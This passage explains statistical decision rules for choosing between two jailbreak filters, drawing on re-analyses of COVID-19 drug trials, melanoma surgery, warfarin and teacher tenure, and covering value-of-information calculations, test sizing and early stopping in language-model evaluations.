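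One scheme from Chugg and colleagues pays out when the evidence first reaches certain levels. A worthless product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching level 20 and at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching level 100. Suppose a filter developer pays $50,000 to enter, and the buyer promises $500,000 at level 20 and another $2.5 million at level 100. If the filter is worthless, each promise costs the buyer at most $25,000 on average, so the developer can't expect to profit. A good filter could earn a limited contract early and a larger one later. Chugg and colleagues also mention work by Velasevic and others, who use related tests to write contracts that protect users of AI services from providers who secretly substitute a weaker model.

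How much of this applies to filters A and B depends on who is choosing and who built them. If the company's own engineers built A in good faith and the test is over, the company has nobody left to deter and gains nothing by rejecting a filter it expects to be better.

Suppose instead that an outside vendor pays $1,000 for the 50 attempts and would earn $500,000 from the contract. The deterrent level is then 0.2%. If 11 attacks succeeded against B, A would have to let through no more than one. The level is this strict because jailbreak tests are cheap compared with drug trials, so a vendor loses little by submitting a worthless measure in the hope that it passes by chance. The company could require a larger and more expensive test, or charge the vendor for taking part. In a version of Tetenov's model where developers choose how much to spend on the trial, the regulator hardly needs the data,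 because it can require spending equal to what a worthless product would earn, and only developers of good products are willing to spend that much.

A regulator that approves safety measures for many developers is in the same position as the FDA, and has good reason to publish a strict threshold and keep to it. This will sometimes look foolish, because if the threshold deters developers from submitting any worthless measures, every measure that fails the test is a good one that failed by chance. The regulator has to reject these measures anyway, or developers will stop believing that it will enforce the threshold.

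A company can be in a position somewhat like a regulator's, because its staff have interests too. One of Bates and colleagues' examples of bluffing is an engineer who submits an ineffective feature. If engineers earn promotions by getting new filters adopted, a manager who adopts every filter with a small lead will soon see many useless ones. The manager could require stronger evidence, but rewarding engineers for how well their filters work after a year would remove the incentive to bluff without rejecting good filters.

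### Leaving the question open

A significance test is easier to defend if people read it as having three possible conclusions: A is better, B is better, or the data don't settle which is better. The third fairly describes a result of six and eleven, and a scientist who doesn't have to make a decision can stop there.

The company can't wait for more evidence, because the chatbot needs a filter tomorrow. According to Tetenov, Herbert Simon argued in 1945 that when someone has to choose between two options at a given time, it makes more sense to take the one that the evidence favours, even by a small margin. Under the significance rule, the company keeps B when the result is unsettled. But if it were launching a new chatbot with no filter installed, the rule would give it no way to choose after an unsettled result.

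The company can act on the third verdict if it can run more tests. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) studies a two-stage experiment in which wrongly adopting a harmful policy counts *K* times as much as wrongly rejecting a good one. The plan with the smallest maximum regret has two cut-offs for the first result. Researchers adopt the policy if the result is above the upper cut-off, reject it if below the lower one, and collect more data if it falls between them. After the second stage, they use a single cut-off to decide. The two first-stage cut-offs can coincide, in which case the researchers should decide after the first stage.

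This resembles a three-way significance test, but the cut-offs come from the precision of the data, the cost of collecting more and the weight *K*, with no special role for 5%. The company also has to choose which filter to use during testing. If replacing a filter takes an afternoon, it can install A, continue testing, and restore B if the new results favour B. A wrong switch would then do harm for only a few weeks. If each replacement takes a month of engineering work, it may be better to keep B until the second set of results arrives.

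Developers can delay public claims, but these claims raise the problem of interested parties again, because a developer who advertises a filter gains from the claim even if it is false. Tetenov gives a similar description of researchers who seek acceptance for their theories.

Tetenov's model suggests that the threshold for public claims should be very strict when tests are cheap. If two filters are equally good, a single one-sided test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding the new one significantly better. A developer who runs ten such tests on fresh attempts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result. In Tetenov's model, repeated trials don't help a developer whose filter is no better if the chance of passing is below the ratio of the trial's cost to the claim's value, because each trial then loses money on average. But 50 jailbreak attempts may cost almost nothing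 compared with the sales that a good headline brings. Readers of such a claim can reasonably ask for a p-value much smaller than 0.05, and for the results of every test the developer ran.

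## Drug trials, cancer surgery and teacher tenure re-analysed as decisions

Hospitals and schools often face the same problem as the company with two filters, and some have published their data. Economists have re-analysed three such choices, about a drug treatment for COVID-19, skin cancer surgery and teacher tenure, to work out how each decision rule would perform.

### A COVID-19 treatment that missed significance

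In January 2020, doctors in Wuhan began testing lopinavir–ritonavir, a pair of HIV drugs, on hospital patients with severe COVID-19. *A Trial of Lopinavir–Ritonavir in Adults Hospitalized with Severe Covid-19* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports results for 99 patients randomly assigned to the drugs plus standard care and 100 assigned to standard care alone. Within 28 days, 19 patients assigned to the drugs (19.2%) and 25 assigned to standard care alone (25.0%) had died. The difference was 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17.3 points in favour of the drugs to 5.7 points against. A z-test gives a p-value of about 0.32.

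Mortality was a secondary outcome. The primary outcome, the time until a patient left hospital or improved by two steps on a seven-step scale, also favoured the drugs, but not significantly (p = 0.09). Stomach and bowel problems were more common with the drugs, and 13 patients stopped taking them early because of side effects, but serious adverse events were more common with standard care. Cao and colleagues concluded that "no benefit was observed", but added that future trials might confirm or exclude a benefit.

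US treatment guidelines then described the results as negative and recommended against using the drugs outside clinical trials. Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, object that a doctor could reasonably have read the same results as suggestive evidence of benefit. They see no reason to favor standard care when the evidence is uncertain, since doctors had developed it in an emergency and nobody had shown that it worked especially well.

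In slides on the same work, Manski and Tetenov add an argument from research ethics. Doctors are supposed to start a randomised trial only if experts disagree about which treatment is better. If some experts expected the drugs to help and others expected them to harm, the profession had no shared reason to favour standard care after the trial. An individual doctor could still have had a reason, because each expert can lean one way even when the group is divided.

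Manski and Tetenov then calculated how the two decision rules perform in a trial of this size. The table assumes that 25% of patients die with standard care. The significance rule uses a two-sided 5% test. Regret is the average number of avoidable deaths per 1,000 future patients.

| True death rate with the drugs | Chance of the wrong choice, significance rule | Regret | Chance of the wrong choice, empirical success rule | Regret |
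|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% | less than 1 | 20% | 10 |
| 20% | 87% | 43 | 21% | 11 |
| 15% | 57% | 57 | 4% | 4 |

Across all possible death rates, the significance rule's maximum regret with 100 patients per group is 7.1 percentage points, which occurs when 66.1% of patients die with standard care and 54.8% with the drugs. The empirical success rule's maximum is 1.2 points, at death rates of 52.7% and 47.3%. Few doctors would have expected rates that high, but the table shows a similar gap between the rules at more realistic rates.

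| Patients per group | Maximum regret, significance rule | Maximum regret, empirical success rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 9.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 4,000 | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

A significance test with 4,000 patients per group therefore offers about the same protection as the empirical success rule with 100 per group. The row for 50 patients also applies to the two filters and closely matches the earlier bell-curve approximation.

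Some COVID-19 trials tested several drugs at once. Manski and Tetenov consider one with 500 patients on standard care and 250 on each of four new treatments, where the true death rates are 25% for standard care and 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% for the others. The usual method is Dunnett's test, which compares each new treatment with standard care and uses a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. Doctors who followed it would choose the best treatment after 71% of trials and keep standard care, only the third-best option, after 26%. Under the empirical success rule, they would choose the best treatment after 93% of trials and the second-best after 7%. The regret is 2.8 percentage points with the test and 0.4 with the empirical success rule. Across all possible death rates, the test's maximum regret is more than three times the rule's.

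All these calculations assume that the number of patients was fixed in advance. Cao and colleagues planned for 160 patients but continued because they considered the trial too small. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* gives a more troubling reason, that the result for the first 160 was not significant. Adding patients until the result is significant produces too many false positives, so if that was the reason, the p-values would be somewhat misleading.

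### What the larger trial found

RECOVERY, a British trial at 176 hospitals, tested the same drugs on many more patients. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) report in *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* that 374 of 1,616 patients given the drugs (23.1%) died within 28 days, compared with 767 of 3,424 who received usual care (22.4%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.7 percentage points in favour of the drugs to 3.2 against, so a benefit as large as the one observed in Wuhan is very unlikely.

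Patients in RECOVERY were older on average than those in Wuhan and typically entered the trial 8 days after their first symptoms, compared with 13 days in Wuhan. Very few were on ventilators. But Horby and colleagues found no benefit in any of the subgroups they had planned to examine. The review *Efficacy of antiviral therapies for COVID-19* covers nine randomised trials of the drugs, none of which found a significant benefit. Seven of these had between 86 and 664 patients and could easily have missed a modest effect, so RECOVERY provides much stronger evidence.

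A doctor who applied the empirical success rule to the Wuhan trial would therefore have prescribed drugs that don't work, while one who required statistical significance would have avoided them. Many countries recommended the drugs, and Horby and colleagues called for those guidelines to change.

This is only weak evidence in favour of the significance rule. If the drugs have no effect on mortality, about 16% of trials the size of the Wuhan one would still show them ahead by at least 5.8 percentage points, so chance could plausibly have produced Cao and colleagues' result. The significance rule leads to the right choice about almost every useless drug because it rejects almost every drug, including 87% of those that would cut the death rate from 25% to 20%. If RECOVERY had found a large benefit instead, that single success would have been equally weak evidence for the empirical success rule.

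To compare the rules by their results, researchers would need a large set of small trials in which the rules disagreed, each followed by a trial big enough to show which choice was better. They would also have to select the trials without regard to their results. Regret calculations substitute for this evidence.

Doctors could still have used a series of failures to set their prior. Suppose the failures had shown that existing drugs rarely change the death rate from a new disease by more than about 4 points, and doctors had therefore used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The Wuhan result would then have shrunk from 5.8 points to about 0.6. That would still favour the drugs on deaths alone, but a doctor who had expected them to raise the death rate by more than about 0.7 points would have kept to standard care. With data this weak, a slightly pessimistic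 prior could change the choice, and no significance test was necessary. *Emerging Therapies for COVID-19*, which compares the value of approving treatments with that of testing them further, also rejects both options for lopinavir–ritonavir.

Manski and Tetenov consider only a single trial and acknowledge having no method yet for decisions made over time as new evidence arrives. This matters because adopting a drug early can make later trials harder. RECOVERY left out patients whose doctors considered lopinavir–ritonavir definitely necessary. If the Wuhan result had convinced most doctors, few patients would have been eligible for the trial that could show they were wrong. However, a doctor who kept applying the empirical success rule would have dropped the drugs once RECOVERY's results came out, because the death rate was slightly lower without them.

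### Surgery or observation for melanoma

The second case concerns how many patients a trial needed. Melanoma is a skin cancer that can spread to the lymph nodes. When a biopsy finds cancer in a nearby node, surgeons can remove the other nodes in the area (dissection), or doctors can monitor them with ultrasound. Dissection may prevent the cancer from spreading further, but it can cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling that may seriously reduce quality of life.

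The second Multicenter Selective Lymphadenectomy Trial (MSLT-II) assigned 1,939 patients, 971 to dissection and 968 to observation. Its investigators had estimated that 1,925 patients would give an 83% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in three-year survival. Manski and Tetenov (2019), in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, calculate that 488 patients would have been enough to choose well between the two options.

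Their calculation starts with a welfare function, a formula that puts every outcome on one scale. A patient who survives for three years counts as 1 and one who dies counts as 0. Lymphedema subtracts *h* in either case. The average welfare of each option is then

- observation: survival rate
- dissection: survival rate − *h* × lymphedema rate.

Manski and Tetenov set *h* at 0.2, based on a study that asked patients how bad they considered lymphedema. Five cases of lymphedema therefore count as much as one death. Doctors who apply the empirical success rule to this formula choose the option with the higher average welfare in the trial, even if its survival rate is lower.

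Manski and Tetenov then used the investigators' plan to infer how much regret to tolerate. The investigators considered a 5-percentage-point difference in survival important and accepted a 17% chance of missing it. The product, 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085, is the regret at that difference, equivalent to 8.5 deaths per 1,000 patients. With 244 patients per group, the empirical success rule's regret never exceeds 0.0085, whatever the true survival and lymphedema rates are, but with 243 it can.

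The investigators never said they would accept a regret of 0.0085, and their plan didn't guarantee one that low. A test with an 83% chance of detecting a 5-point difference is much more likely to miss a smaller one. With the bell-curve approximation, its largest regret is roughly 0.018, at a difference of about 2.8 points, which it misses about 62% of the time. That is about twice the figure Manski and Tetenov took from the plan, so they hold the smaller trial to a stricter standard than the original design met.

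However, more patients could have been useful. The 1,451 additional patients, for a total of 1,939, would have halved the maximum regret of the empirical success rule to about 0.0043. This reduction could be worthwhile if many future patients face the same choice. Manski and Tetenov suggest that the investigators could also have used the additional patients to test more than two treatments.

Manski and Tetenov restrict their argument to trials that help doctors choose between treatments already in use, because the design of drug-approval trials may also have to account for legal constraints and companies' incentives.

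### Warfarin and the choice of a primary outcome

The melanoma investigators based their sample size on survival alone. Manski describes a similar problem in trials of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors give it to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, but warfarin can also cause serious bleeding. Researchers usually treat stroke as the primary outcome and bleeding as a secondary one, even though bleeding is dangerous enough that doctors strongly warn patients about it.

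Manski would instead compare treatments by their expected utility over four possible outcomes for each patient: neither a stroke nor major bleeding, a stroke only, bleeding only, or both.

He gives no figures, but hypothetical ones show how much the choice of primary outcome can matter. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, warfarin prevents 30 strokes and causes 20 additional major bleeds. A large enough trial would find a significant reduction in strokes, and its report might describe the drug as effective. But the drug does more good than harm only if a major bleed is less than 1.5 times as bad as a stroke. A patient who is unusually likely to bleed, or who particularly fears bleeding, could reasonably refuse it.

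Separate totals for strokes and bleeding are enough only if having both is as bad as the two harms added together. If it is much worse, perhaps because a patient weakened by a stroke is less likely to survive the bleeding, researchers also need to report how many patients had both. A company comparing filters may need a similar count, for example of users wrongly refused twice in one conversation, if they are much more likely to leave than users refused once.

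### Teacher tenure

The third case comes from schools. In Education Next's *Presumed Averageness*, the economist Thomas Kane asks readers to imagine that they have had a heart attack and can choose between a hospital where 75% of heart attack patients die and one where 20% do. Few people would be indifferent, even if neither rate differed significantly from the average. These percentages could come from three deaths among four patients at one hospital and one among five at the other, for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.21.

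Kane draws on Herbert Simon's 1945 argument for taking whichever option the evidence favours. The argument applies when the decision-maker must choose between two options, cannot wait for more data, and would lose about as much by wrongly rejecting one as by wrongly rejecting the other.

A school that decides whether to give a teacher tenure, a permanent position, is in effect choosing between that teacher and an unknown new one. Kane compares two rules. Under the first, the school presumes the teacher is average and denies tenure only if the evidence shows the teacher is significantly worse. Under the second, the school grants tenure only if it expects the teacher to do better than the average novice.

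Kane and Douglas Staiger compared these rules using data from three large urban school districts. They measured each teacher's value-added, an estimate of how much the teacher improves pupils' test scores. They studied teachers with at least six years of results, which let them check what a single year's score predicted about a teacher's career average.

| | Average until proven below average | Better than the average novice |
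|---|---|---|
| Teachers denied tenure | fewer than 1% | the bottom 25% |
| Teachers granted tenure | more than 99% | 75% |

The rules lead to different decisions about teachers between the 1st and 25th percentiles. Of these teachers, 86% were worse than the average teacher over their careers. Kane concludes that the first rule protects the other 14% but harms the children taught by the 86%.

The 86% figure overstates the second rule's accuracy because it compares the dismissed teachers with the average teacher. Their replacements would be novices, who are slightly worse on average. Among teachers at the 25th percentile, three quarters were worse than the average teacher, but only half were worse than the average novice. A bell-curve model that fits these two figures predicts that 87% of teachers in the disputed group would be below average, close to Kane's result, and that about 69% would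 be worse than the average novice. So roughly three in ten of the teachers who lost their jobs would have been better than a typical replacement. The rule would still raise average test scores, because keeping the others would lower scores by more than dismissing these better teachers would.

Tenure also fits Simon's conditions less well than a choice between hospitals. A school may be able to extend a teacher's probation by a year and collect more data. The two possible mistakes also affect different people, since wrongly granting tenure can harm pupils for decades and wrongly denying it can end a good teacher's career. A school that gave more weight to the harm to teachers would want a cut-off below the 25th percentile, though hardly one so low that it dismissed fewer than 1% of teachers.

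Kane's comparison also assumes that the supply of new teachers would stay the same. If schools dismissed a quarter of candidates for tenure, they would need many more recruits, and the additional ones might be worse. The greater risk of dismissal might also deter good people from teaching. The figures cover only teachers with six years of scores, who may differ from those who left earlier.

### Disagreement about welfare

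Regret calculations show how a decision rule performs under a chosen measure of welfare, assuming that the sample resembles the people the decision will affect. Both the measure and the assumption have to be justified separately. Kane's calculation uses pupils' test scores to measure teachers' value, so a parent who cares more about whether children enjoy school may reject the ranking without disputing the statistics.

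The melanoma trial shows how much the measure can matter. Assuming dissection causes lymphedema in a quarter of patients, the table gives, for three values of *h*, the approximate number of patients needed to keep regret below 0.0085 and the improvement in survival at which dissection and observation are equally good.

| Value of *h* | Patients needed per group | Break-even improvement in survival |
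|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 points |
| 0.2 | 244 | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 325 | 12.5 points |

The sample size changes fairly little, so Manski and Tetenov's conclusion that a much smaller trial would have been enough doesn't depend on the exact value of *h*, but the choice of treatment does. If dissection improved survival by 3 points, a patient who gave lymphedema no weight should have the operation, while one who agreed with the value of 0.2 should choose observation. A larger trial would measure the improvement more precisely, but it wouldn't show which patient had the right value of *h*.

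## When to collect more data before choosing

Filter A has the higher expected net benefit under either the uniform priors or the sceptical one, so the company should use it for now. The probability that B is better is about 10% under the uniform priors and 23% under the sceptical one. This doesn't change the current choice, but it affects whether to keep testing, which Claxton treated as a separate decision. Further tests are worth paying for only if they could lead the company to switch filters and the switch would prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

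### What perfect information would be worth

Economists call the expected gain from a better-informed choice the value of information. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) defines several versions for health services. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from removing all uncertainty before choosing. It equals the expected loss from the best choice on current evidence, because perfect information would prevent that loss.

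For the company, this is the expected loss from choosing A, which is 0.35 percentage points with uniform priors. Over 10,000 attack attempts, learning the true rates would prevent about 35 successful attacks on average. There is about a 90% chance that the company would find that A is better and change nothing, and about a 10% chance that it would return to B and prevent about 350 successful attacks.

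With the sceptical prior, perfect information is worth 0.55 points, or 55 attacks. It is worth this much, even though the sceptical prior leaves less uncertainty about the size of the difference, because that prior puts A's expected advantage much closer to zero. Learning the true difference is therefore more likely to reverse the choice.

No test of the two rates can be worth more than knowing both exactly. If a successful attack does $10 of harm, a company with uniform priors should therefore spend no more than $350 on further tests for this choice.

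### What another sample would be worth

A real test reduces uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. The expected value of sample information is the average gain from a test of a given size and design, which the company can estimate before running the test.

1. With uniform priors, A's expected advantage *m* is 9.6 points, and the posterior for the true difference has a variance *v* of about 55.
2. After *n* more attempts per filter, the expected advantage will have moved up or down. The standard deviation of its new value, seen from today, is *τ* = √(*v* × *n*/(*n* + 52)), where 52 is the 50 attempts already run plus 2 for the prior.
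3. The company will return to B only if the new value is below zero. The average gain is *τ*φ(*m*/*τ*) − *m*Φ(−*m*/*τ*), the formula for the expected loss with *τ* in place of the posterior standard deviation.

The table gives the results for 10,000 future attacks, with a similar calculation for the sceptical prior.

| Further attempts per filter | Attacks prevented, uniform priors | Attacks prevented, sceptical prior |
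|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 5 |
| 200 | 22 | 25 |
| 500 | 29 | 39 |
| Unlimited | 35 | 55 |

A very small additional test can be useless because no result would change the choice. If the company ran five more attempts per filter, the worst result for A would be five successes against A and none against B. Each filter would then have let through 11 of 55 attempts, so the company would still have no reason to switch to B.

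Fenwick and colleagues call the value of a test minus its cost the expected net benefit of sampling. Suppose each attempt costs $2 and each successful attack does $100 of harm. With uniform priors, 200 more attempts per filter are worth about $2,200 and cost $800, while 500 more are worth about $2,900 and cost $2,000, so the smaller test has the higher expected net benefit. With the sceptical prior, the larger test's is slightly higher. If a successful attack does only $10 of harm, none of these tests is worth its cost with either prior.

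The company can also decide what to study by calculating the value of learning one quantity while the others stay uncertain. Suppose A refuses an extra 0.5% of harmless requests, a successful attack is as bad as 2,000 wrongful refusals, and attacks are equally likely to make up one request in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Learning the true share of attacks would be worth about 1,540 wrongful refusals per million requests, compared with about 1,210 for learning both attack success rates exactly. Searching the logs to estimate the share of attacks may therefore be a better use of time than running more jailbreaks, especially if it costs less.

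These figures cover only the uncertainty the company put into its model. Fenwick and colleagues warn that an analysis leaves out any uncertainty about quantities the analysts treated as known. The figure of 35 attacks therefore doesn't account for the chance that A has a hidden fault or that the test attempts don't resemble real ones.

### Delay and reversibility

Testing takes time, and attacks continue in the meantime. At 10,000 attacks a year, the chatbot faces about 192 a week. With uniform priors, B is expected to let through about 18 more attacks a week than A. Two weeks of waiting would therefore let through about 37 more attacks, which is more than even perfect information would be expected to prevent. With the sceptical prior, the expected difference is only about 6 attacks a week, so the company could wait four weeks for a test with 200 attempts per filter and expect the results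 to prevent roughly as many attacks as the delay let through.

The company can avoid this cost by installing A first and testing afterwards, as long as it can easily go back. Fenwick and colleagues call the equivalent policy for new medical treatments "approval with research". The alternative is "only in research", which Dakin and Wordsworth suggested for the steroid nasal spray. It may be better when adoption requires spending that the health service can't recover, such as on buildings or equipment.

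The same can happen with a filter. Suppose A requires a long contract with an outside vendor that the company can't cancel and that costs as much as the harm from 500 successful attacks. The table compares three plans over a year, using uniform priors and a one-week test with 200 more attempts per filter. Each figure is the expected gain over keeping B, measured in successful attacks prevented, before subtracting the cost of the test.

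| Plan | Switching is free | Contract costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Install A and stop testing | 962 | 462 |
| Install A, test, and return to B if it looks better | 983 | 483 |
| Keep B for a week, test, then choose | 964 | 539 |

If switching is free, the company should install A immediately and keep testing. If switching requires the contract, the company should wait until the week of testing is over, because if A does badly, it can avoid the whole cost of the contract. This can justify keeping B after a nonsignificant result, but the justification depends on the contract and the length of the test rather than on the p-value.

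### Samples large enough for a near-optimal choice

The value of a future sample depends on a prior. For researchers who don't have one, Manski and Tetenov's 2016 article on trial size proposes choosing a sample large enough to keep maximum regret below a tolerable level, ε. They later applied this method to the melanoma trial.

An earlier version of the article, Manski and Tetenov (2015), *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, has a table of the exact number of cases each option needs when there are two options with yes-or-no outcomes.

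| Maximum regret | Empirical success rule | One-sided 5% test | One-sided 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 3 points | 17 | 382 | 879 |
| 5 points | 6 | 138 | 310 |
| 10 points | 2 | 33 | 79 |

The figure of 145 also follows from the bell-curve approximation, by setting 0.17 × √(0.5/*n*) equal to 0.01.

Conventional planning leads to much larger trials. Manski and Tetenov find that 80% power at the 5% level can require 30,912 cases per option to detect a difference of 1 point, 3,434 for 3 points and 309 for 10 points. If decision-makers then choose based on the test result, the trial with 3,434 cases per option has a maximum regret of 1.02 points, about the same as the empirical success rule achieves with 145.

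With 309 cases per option, the test's regret is 2 points at the 10-point difference the trial was designed to detect. As in the melanoma trial, regret is higher at somewhat smaller differences, where it peaks at 3.4 points. The empirical success rule would have a maximum of about 0.7 points.

With six attempts per filter, among the smallest samples in the table, the company would often choose the worse filter, though the average loss would stay below 5 points. Six attempts would still be far too few to decide whether either filter was safe enough to deploy.

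The company's 50 attempts per filter give a maximum regret of 1.7 points, and 95 more per filter would reduce it to 1. Whether that is worth the money depends on how ε was chosen, and the theory doesn't provide a value for it. Manski and Tetenov suggest using the smallest difference that matters in practice, which trial planners already have to specify. In *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, Tetenov (2017) mentions a suspicion that researchers often choose this difference to justify a sample size they had already settled on for other reasons, and ε could be chosen the same way.

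These sample sizes also depend on the pool representing all real attacks. Manski and Tetenov's formulas can guarantee a maximum regret of 1 point only if the pool leaves out less than 1% of those attacks.

*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* (2018) re-analysed a trial of an intervention that saved money and improved health, to see what smaller samples would have shown. Smaller samples made a nonsignificant result more likely but hardly changed the case for adopting the intervention. The decision was easy because the intervention improved both health and cost, so a trial with a closer result might have needed more of its patients to support a choice.

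### Testing on part of a population

In some tests, the participants are among the people the decision is meant to help. Marketers often send two versions of an email to part of a mailing list and then send the more successful one to everyone else. A larger test makes them more likely to find the better version, but more people receive the worse one during the test and fewer are left to benefit from the result.

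Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, derive the test size that maximizes expected profit. Let *N* be the number of customers, *s* the standard deviation of individual outcomes, and σ the standard deviation of the prior for each version's average outcome. If *k* = (*s*/σ)² and the outcomes and priors follow bell curves, the best number of customers per version is

*n* = √(*Nk*/4 + 9*k*²/16) − 3*k*/4.

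This test size grows roughly with the square root of *N* for large populations. It falls as σ rises, because large differences between versions show up in a small test. A conventional power calculation ignores *N* and can recommend a test larger than the whole population.

In one application, Feit and Berman used 2,101 earlier website tests to set a prior, then planned a test for a page with 100,000 expected visitors. The conventional test is sized for 80% power to detect a 2% relative increase in clicks.

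| Plan | Visitors per version in the test | Chance of choosing the worse version | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 50% | 68,000 |
| Conventional test size | 18,468 | 3.6% | 69,060 |
| Profit-maximizing test size | 2,284 | 10.0% | 69,536 |

The smaller test leads to the wrong choice almost three times as often but produces 476 more clicks. Feit and Berman assume the marketer chooses the better-performing version after either test, even if the difference is not significant, so this gain comes entirely from the test size. They also find that making a test too small is worse than making it too large by the same number of visitors.

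Their other examples show even larger differences. For an online advertising campaign with a million potential customers, the best test uses 11,391 customers per group, while a conventional test would need 4.8 million.

A marketer can do slightly better by adjusting the split continuously. Thompson sampling does this by assigning each new visitor to a version with a probability equal to the current probability that the version is the better one. In the website example, it produces 136 more expected clicks than the best fixed test, which may not justify the extra engineering.

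This theory applies to a trial of the filters on real traffic. If the company expects 10,000 attacks and has a prior equivalent to the sceptical one, with both rates around 17%, the formula gives a test size of about 450 real attacks per filter. A conventional test for a 2-point difference would need about 5,500 per filter, which is more in total than the 10,000 it expects. But the company would have to recognise real attacks and tell which ones succeeded, which is much harder than counting clicks. When red-teamers run the attempts in a laboratory, a success harms nobody, so the company should instead weigh the value of more attempts against their price and the delay.

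Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, ask which test sizes a decision-maker can rule out without a prior. They assume that the test divides *m* people equally between two options and that the rest get the option with the better average result. If the true difference is *d*, the total regret is

*m*|*d*|/2 + (*N* − *m*)|*d*| × Φ(−ρ√(*m*/2)),

where ρ is |*d*| divided by the square root of the sum of the two outcome variances. The first term is the loss during the test, when half the participants get the worse option. The second is the expected loss from choosing the wrong option for everyone else.

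Under these assumptions, testing more than a third of the population is provably always a mistake, because testing exactly a third has lower regret whenever the options differ. The fraction comes from the case where ρ is very small. The chance of a wrong choice is then one half minus a multiple of √*m*, so regret is smallest where (*N* − *m*)√*m* is largest, at *m* = *N*/3. Larger differences are easier to detect, so they call for smaller tests.

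A third is therefore an upper limit, and the best sample size is often far smaller. With 10,000 attacks, the best size is about 370 attacks in total if the true rates are 12% and 22%, and about 2,230 if they are 16% and 18%. The company can't know the true rates, but if it considers a difference of less than 2 percentage points unlikely, it has little reason to test more than about 2,230 attacks.

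Kawato and Sakaguchi also ran simulations based on data from a job-training experiment. Testing half of a population of 20,000 led to the wrong choice in 14.5% of simulations, compared with 18.7% for testing a third. The larger test still had higher regret, at 31.9% of the largest possible loss compared with 28.2%. The upper limit was nearly the best size here because the effect of training was tiny compared with the variation in people's earnings.

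The limit of one third applies only to two options. Kawato and Sakaguchi find that with three or more options whose variances differ even slightly, regret comparisons alone can't rule out any test size.

### A stopping rule for language-model evaluations

Testers can look at the results as they arrive and stop when they have enough, instead of fixing the sample size in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for evaluations of language models.

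By default, optstop's main rule ends testing when the 97% credible interval (a range that contains the true value with 97% posterior probability) is narrower than a width the tester chooses, such as 5 percentage points. Optstop applies this rule to repeated runs of a single prompt and to the average over all prompts for one model and task. It estimates the average with a hierarchical model, which combines results from different prompts while allowing some to be harder than others. A second rule ends testing if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

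Tests of rare events need extra caution because a run with no successes can produce a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the rule. In a simple model with a uniform prior, 68 failed jailbreaks in a row would narrow the interval to less than 5 percentage points, but with the multiplier, testers would need about 350.

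Pilditch checked the method on nine evaluations, each with about 200 prompts and 10 runs per prompt. He ran all of the roughly 2,000 trials in each evaluation, recorded where optstop would have stopped, and compared the score at that point with the final one. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and the scores differed by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. For the three evaluations with right-or-wrong answers, which are the most similar to jailbreak tests, it would have saved 59% to 84%.

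The savings were large partly because each prompt was run ten times, and Pilditch notes that smaller tests offer less room for savings. A company that ran each jailbreak once would probably save much less. The nine evaluations also measured mathematics, knowledge and writing rather than safety, and none had a success rate low enough to trigger the extra caution, which Pilditch tested separately.

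Choosing between two filters can take less data than estimating precisely how safe each one is. With independent attempts and observed attack success rates of 12% for A and 22% for B, a 97% interval 5 percentage points wide would require about 800 attempts against A and 1,300 against B. If 2 of 50 attacks had succeeded against A and 30 of 50 against B, A would already be the obvious choice, but optstop would continue testing. A company that only wants to choose a filter should stop when no further test is worth its cost. Optstop is better suited to measuring how safe a filter is.

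### What early stopping does to p-values and posteriors

A p-value depends on the testers' plan for when to stop collecting data. The usual 5% limit on false positives assumes a single test at a fixed sample size. If testers check for significance after every batch, each check adds another chance of a false positive. When the filters are equally good, the probability of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is about 8% with two equally spaced checks, 14% with five, and 19% with ten. It approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

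If the company finds a p-value of 0.18, runs 50 more attempts per filter and tests all the data again at the 0.05 level, its real false-positive rate is about 8%. It can correct this with a stricter threshold at each check, such as 0.016 for five checks, but it has to plan the checks in advance.

The same data can give different p-values depending on when the testers planned to stop. Suppose they want to know whether a filter lets through fewer than half of attacks, and 3 of 12 attacks succeed. The one-sided p-value is 0.073 if they planned to run 12 attacks, but 0.033 if they planned to stop at the third success. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean of the attack success rate is 4/14, or about 29%, under either plan.

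Pilditch relies on this property, which statisticians call the stopping rule principle. A posterior depends only on the prior and on how probable the observed data are under each possible rate. The decision to stop adds no information if the testers based it only on data already included in the analysis.

Some stopping rules can still lead to a bad choice. An engineer who wants A to win could run one attempt against each filter at a time and stop as soon as B has let through one more attack than A. If A's true rate of letting attacks through is 22% and B's is 12%, the engineer will reach that point 48% of the time, given unlimited attempts. With a fixed test of 50 attempts per filter, the empirical success rule would choose A only about 9% of the time.

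The posterior is still correct for such a test. If the two filters have rates of 12% and 22% and each is equally likely to be the better one, a lead of one success for A gives a 67% probability that A is better. A is in fact better in 67% of the engineer's tests that stop at that point. A manager who has to choose immediately should choose A, but should treat 67% as weak evidence and consider running more attempts. A report that gave only the winner, or left out tests that never reached the stopping point, would hide how weak the evidence is.

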